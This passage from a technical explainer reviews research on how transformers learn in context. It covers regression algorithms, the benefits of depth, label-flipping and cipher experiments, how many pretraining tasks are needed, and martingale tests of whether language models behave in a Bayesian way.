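- With one layer, it was a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor.
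- With two to four layers, it was ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights.
- With eight or more, it was ordinary least squares.

They also trained a second network to read intermediate results from a 16-layer model's internal states on problems with four variables. It could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the solution w from about layer 12, which is the order in which one would calculate them. This suggests that the model calculates the solution in stages, although a quantity can be readable from a model's states without the model using it.

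Many procedures reach the least squares answer, so matching it doesn't show which algorithm a transformer uses. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions after each layer with the steps of different procedures. The predictions improved much faster across layers than gradient descent does across steps. They improved at a similar rate to iterative Newton's method, which finds the matrix inverse in the least squares formula by repeated correction, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three Newton steps.

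That method is fast because it squares the relative error at each step. Suppose we want the inverse of 4, which is 0.25, and start from 0.2. Replacing each guess m with 2m − 4m² gives 0.24 and then 0.2496, so the relative error falls from 20% to 4% to 0.16%. Gradient descent cuts the error by a roughly constant factor at each step, and becomes very slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

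Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained on such uneven inputs handled them well, so the difficulty Garg's model had with them probably came from its training data. But whether the models use gradient descent or Newton's method is less clear-cut than it appears, because Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. On a simpler regression task, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) finds that the model mainly learns to calculate the solution directly. These models may not all use the same algorithm.

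### When more layers help

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares shallow and deep transformers that can pass the same total amount of information between positions. A deeper model can use the results of one layer to determine what the next layer measures about w, whereas a one-layer model's measurements are fixed in advance.

Whether this helps depends on how the functions were drawn. If the weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, as in Garg's experiments, the result of one measurement does not affect which measurement would be most useful next, so the theory predicts no gain from depth. Raj and Reddy also built a distribution in which each w corresponds to a path through a branching tree. The first measurement shows which branch to follow, and therefore what to measure next.

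Trained models behaved as predicted. With Gaussian weights, one-layer and multi-layer models had about the same error. With tree-like weights, the multi-layer model beat the best strategy the researchers could find that fixed its measurements in advance, but did worse than their step-by-step strategy. The researchers then replaced some of the model's internal choices with those it had made for a different path. The error rose sharply if the paths separated early and the swap was in an early layer, which is direct evidence that the model used earlier results to direct later steps.

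This seems to conflict with Akyürek's finding that deeper models do better on Gaussian weights, probably because Raj and Reddy's theory assumes a very large number of examples. With that many, the overlaps between inputs average out, and one step like that of von Oswald and colleagues is enough. With only eight or 20 examples, the overlaps remain, and extra layers can correct for them.

### How efficiently the models use examples

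A transformer can reach low error while using more examples than necessary. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noisy combinations of waves and counted how many examples they needed to reach a given accuracy. The transformers needed about as many as the best possible method to reach low accuracy, but often about 1.5 times as many to reach high accuracy.

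A small constant error could produce this pattern. Suppose that after n examples the best method has an error of 1/n and the transformer has an error of 1/n + 0.01. To reach an error of 0.1, the best method needs 10 examples and the transformer needs about 11. To reach 0.03, the best method needs about 33 and the transformer needs 50. The transformer never reaches 0.01. Joo and Klabjan proved that a model can avoid such a decline only under strict conditions, such as having almost no excess error. Some of their test prompts were twice as long as those in training, which may have added to the gap.

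In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable result for a harder kind of problem. They estimate one quantity, such as the average effect of a medical treatment, without assuming a simple form for the rest of the data. An estimate is called efficient if its error is as small as possible in large samples. Achieving this usually requires deriving a separate correction for each quantity.

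Yan and colleagues instead trained a transformer on simulated datasets, each labelled with its true answer. The transformer returns an estimate and a margin of error in about 0.02 seconds, without any such correction. In their experiments, it generally had the lowest error of the methods compared, and its margins contained the true answer about as often as they should.

They also proved that the estimates are efficient if the simulations are varied enough and the transformer and its training set are large enough. The two papers are compatible because the proof lets the model and its training grow with the size of the dataset, while Joo and Klabjan gave a fixed model more and more examples. The guarantee covers almost all populations similar to the simulated ones. An analyst usually has one particular population, and extending the guarantee to it may require exponentially more training data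 as the simulations become more complex.

### From trained models to language models

Garg and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how far large language models learn this way. They suggest that the performance of models trained specifically to learn from examples may indicate an upper limit on what a model like GPT-3 can do.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) challenges the gradient-descent account. It compares in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two changed the model's predictions differently, and how well they agreed varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The paper concludes that their equivalence is still an open hypothesis and notes that the weights researchers construct by hand have properties that real language models lack.

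Language models may still be able to fit functions by some other means. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tests GPT-4 and Claude 3 on linear and non-linear functions, with only examples in the prompt, and describes such models as capable regressors. These tests are closer to ordinary use than Garg's experiments, whose main advantage was that Garg and colleagues knew every function their model had trained on. The text used to train GPT-4 and Claude 3 is not public and may well have included many similar tables of numbers.

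## Whether models recall known tasks or learn new ones, and whether this is Bayesian

Researchers don't need to know what was in a language model's training text to test whether it learns from the examples in its prompt. They can change the examples so that the model's existing knowledge gives the wrong answer, or so that the examples no longer show which answer goes with which input. Then they measure how much the model's answers change.

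### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of tasks such as marking a review as positive or negative, with randomly chosen labels. They used 26 datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They queried each model in two ways, picking either the label that best followed the input or the label that made the input most probable, and so counted 12 models.

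Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and the models generally still did better than with no examples. Example inputs from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues conclude that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt.

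The Stanford AI Lab blog post presents this as support for the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. Random labels remove one source of evidence about the concept, but the inputs, the set of possible labels and the format still help identify it.

That reading depends on the model's prior. Suppose labels match the reviews 90% of the time under an ordinary sentiment concept and 50% of the time under a concept in which labels are meaningless. If eight of 16 random labels match, they are about 3,500 times as likely under the meaningless concept as under the sentiment one. A Bayesian model would stay with sentiment only if its prior favored sentiment by more than that ratio. Such a prior is plausible, since people seldom label reviews at random, but the experiment does not test it.

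Some individual effects were also large compared with the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts. In Frieda Rong's 2021 test, GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals, an odd pairing that it could only have learned from the examples.

### Flipped labels

A Bayesian model could ignore random labels and still follow consistently reversed ones, because only the reversed labels contain a pattern to learn. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that "positive" and "negative" have swapped meanings. If labels are 90% reliable, each reversed example multiplies those odds by nine, so after four examples they are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of a swap. With random labels, the matches and mismatches roughly cancel out. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise argues that adapting to flipped labels is consistent with Bayesian learning.

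Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM trained further on instructions did not fall below chance. Those versions were, however, better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction training seems to have helped the models learn new labels but also made them rely more on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

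Smaller models do not ignore the labels either. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made predictions significantly worse.

More recent tests on small models appear to conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples cannot override what labels mean. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% when given correct examples but 47.4% when given eight examples with flipped labels. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some that do not use attention, learned flipped tasks from examples.

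The two findings may be compatible. Without examples, Krishna Kumar's model agreed with the flipped labels only about 10% of the time. Eight examples raised this to 52.6%, a large gain that still left the model near chance. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which conflicted with the flipped examples. Accuracy was still falling as examples were added, and the experiment does not show what the models would do with 32, the number Wei and colleagues used for two-class tasks.

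### Identical and nonsense labels

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a case where the examples almost completely override a model's prior knowledge. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified short descriptions as fitting a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models identified dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

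In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. Liu sees this drop as a sign that the model does not update smoothly. But exact Bayesian inference could produce the same drop, because a single "dog" label rules out the rule "always answer cat".

Liu also used labels drawn from five nonsense words. The models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu calls this inconsistent with the account of Xie and colleagues, arguing that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But the labels do show which words can appear in the answer, even if they don't show which word goes with which description. A concept that includes the answer format would lead to the same behaviour, so this result is weak evidence against the Bayesian account.

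In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when the answer in every example was "cat", but the later layers reversed this. The model had recalled the right answer before the prompt overrode it.

### Ciphers

Experiments that change the labels leave the input readable, so a model can still recognise the task from it. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead changed the input by replacing part of the vocabulary according to a fixed code, so that every "school" might become "apple". For comparison, they replaced the same words with a new random word each time they appeared, which left no code to learn. If a model does better with the fixed code, the improvement should come from learning within the prompt.

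The table shows that advantage in percentage points with 20 examples.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

On Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage grew to 10.1 points with 50 examples. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more accurate overall but gained no more from the fixed code. The models may have learned from the prompt without deciphering the code. If "today" replaces "love", for example, a model could learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews. Even that is hard to explain as recall of a known task.

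A model may learn a pattern from its prompt but be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could apply a layout of states learned from the prompt to another task. They often could not, though frontier models did better than open-weight ones, especially when the layout was a simple line.

### How many training tasks it takes

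No one can list the tasks a language model has trained on, so Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear functions of eight variables in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and trained a transformer only on those, with new inputs and noise each time. They then tested it on new weight vectors from the same distribution, using prompts of up to 16 examples.

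They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the function must be one of the M training tasks, and averages over them:

w_avg = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp[ −(1/(2σ²)) · Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² ]

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25, and p_i is the posterior probability of training task i. Tasks that fit the examples badly get very little weight. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

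The other is ridge regression:

w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when any weight vector is possible and the prior is Gaussian. With a variance of 1 for each weight, the most probable w is the one that minimises

Σ_j (y_j − w·x_j)² + σ²|w|²

The first term measures the error on the examples, and the second comes from the prior, which favours small weights. Because the posterior is also Gaussian, its peak is its mean, which gives the best prediction. As the noise approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and ridge regression becomes least squares, which Garg and colleagues' transformer matched on noiseless data.

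The two predictors can give very different estimates even with one variable. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the true weight in a new prompt is 0.5. After one example with input 1 and output 0.5, the averaging predictor estimates 0.96 and ridge regression estimates 0.40. After eight such examples, ridge regression estimates 0.48, while the averaging predictor's estimate has moved further from the true weight, to 1.

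With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the averaging predictor, doing well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the averaging predictor.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With up to 2^14 tasks (16,384), the extra training eventually made the transformer's predictions more like the averaging predictor's, but with 2^15 tasks (32,768) or more, it made them more like those of ridge regression. The second result is surprising because the averaging predictor would have given a lower training loss. Even in the shortest run with 32,768 tasks, the transformer was trained on each task about 3,900 times.

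The transformer outperformed the averaging predictor even when the researchers blurred the predictor's prior by the amount that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not simply remembering the tasks imprecisely. Training a smaller transformer for four times as long did not move its threshold. Limited capacity may still play a part, since making that small model wider or deeper raised the threshold.

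The number of tasks needed rose only from roughly 2^14 to 2^16 as the number of variables went from 8 to 32, although the number needed to cover the space of possible functions grows exponentially. Garg and colleagues' good results with 10,000 training vectors fit this pattern, and so does the GINC transformer's failure on new concepts after training on only five.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

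Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian because its predictions differ from those based on a prior containing only the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a model can only choose among tasks from its training, but it does not settle whether the model's predictions follow Bayes's rule under some other prior.

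Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an explanation for the wider prior. They treat pretraining as a choice between strategies, such as memorising tasks or using a general method. The choice favours strategies that are simple and predict the data well. Their framework predicts a transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using its weights.

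Complexity could matter because memorising more functions takes more numbers, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same. By a rough count, memorising 64 functions of eight variables takes 512 numbers, and memorising 32,768 takes 262,144. On this view, a lower loss should still justify memorisation if training continues long enough. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold, though their longest runs stopped at two million steps.

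### Testing language models for Bayesian behaviour

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that does not require knowing the model's prior. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of the same coin. A model treats such data as exchangeable if it gives every ordering the same probability:

p(z_1, …, z_n) = p(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ

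A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti links this to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, a model's distribution over infinite sequences is exchangeable exactly when its predictions match those of a Bayesian who assumes each observation is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n) for every k

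The model's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one. If the model first generates some data itself, its prediction should not change on average, because that data contains no new information about the world.

Suppose a Bayesian considers all biases of a coin equally likely and sees three heads in four tosses. The probability that the next toss is heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. After one more toss, the probability would rise to 5/7 if it landed heads and fall to 4/7 if it landed tails. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is again 2/3.

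Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their prompts described the data as independent draws from one distribution and listed some observations. They then had each model generate many continuations and checked whether the results fell within the 95% range for a reference Bayesian model.

- **Coin tosses:** After 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated tosses.
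- **Gaussian numbers:** With a true mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71, although a Bayesian who knew the true variance of 1 could not go below 1.
- **Patient records:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on invented records that linked fever to a disease.

In a separate check on coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate as the number of observations grew, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate. Overall, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models with instruction training, and Falck and colleagues suspect this training made their behaviour less Bayesian.

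Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures on short continuations are good evidence against it for these models and tasks, but the failures on longer ones are harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A model could therefore be nearly Bayesian in a single prediction and still fail over a long run. Falck and colleagues also cite work by Akyürek, Panwar and others in which transformers trained on simpler problems come close to the Bayesian answer.

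### What the test means for Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues do not treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable, because their order matters in a hidden Markov model. An exact Bayesian predictor for that model could therefore fail the martingale test.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They argue that the theory's other assumptions make it behave much like a model with independent examples, so their test is still relevant. This is a reasonable approximation because the delimiter limits how much one example influences the next. But the theorems concern only the most probable answer. If a model's estimated probability of heads drifts from 70% to 80%, it violates the martingale property without changing its top answer. The results therefore count more against using language models for calibrated probabilities than against the claim that examples help a model identify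 a task.

### Recovering what a model has inferred

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use a model's own continuations to estimate its prior and posterior. They work with small transformers trained on coin tosses, draws from urns, linear functions and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before).

In the coin-toss experiments, the model receives a prompt of tosses and generates many long continuations. The share of heads is calculated for each completed sequence, and the distribution of those shares approximates the model's posterior over the coin's bias. The same procedure with an empty prompt gives the model's prior. In one test, the prompt had five heads in 32 tosses, and the recovered posterior closely matched the correct one.

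This reveals differences between models that may not show in their average predictions. Suppose two models see one example of a linear function, with input (1, 1) and output 1. Both may estimate the weights as (0.5, 0.5) on average and so predict an average of 0 for the input (1, −1). But one may assign the highest probability to values near 0, while the other assigns most of its probability to values well above or well below 0.

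For linear functions, a transformer trained on eight tasks had a prior concentrated on those tasks. With more training tasks, its posterior moved towards the one for a Gaussian prior. The change that Raventós and colleagues found in predictions therefore also appears in the posterior. With 32 tasks, the transformer first came close to the general solution, then shifted to the memorised tasks as training continued.

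Given a prompt from outside its training tasks, the model trained on eight tasks matched neither posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the model inferred something else or their method failed. The method requires a model's continuations to become approximately exchangeable. Falck and colleagues found that this was often not true of the language models they tested, so the method may not work on those models.
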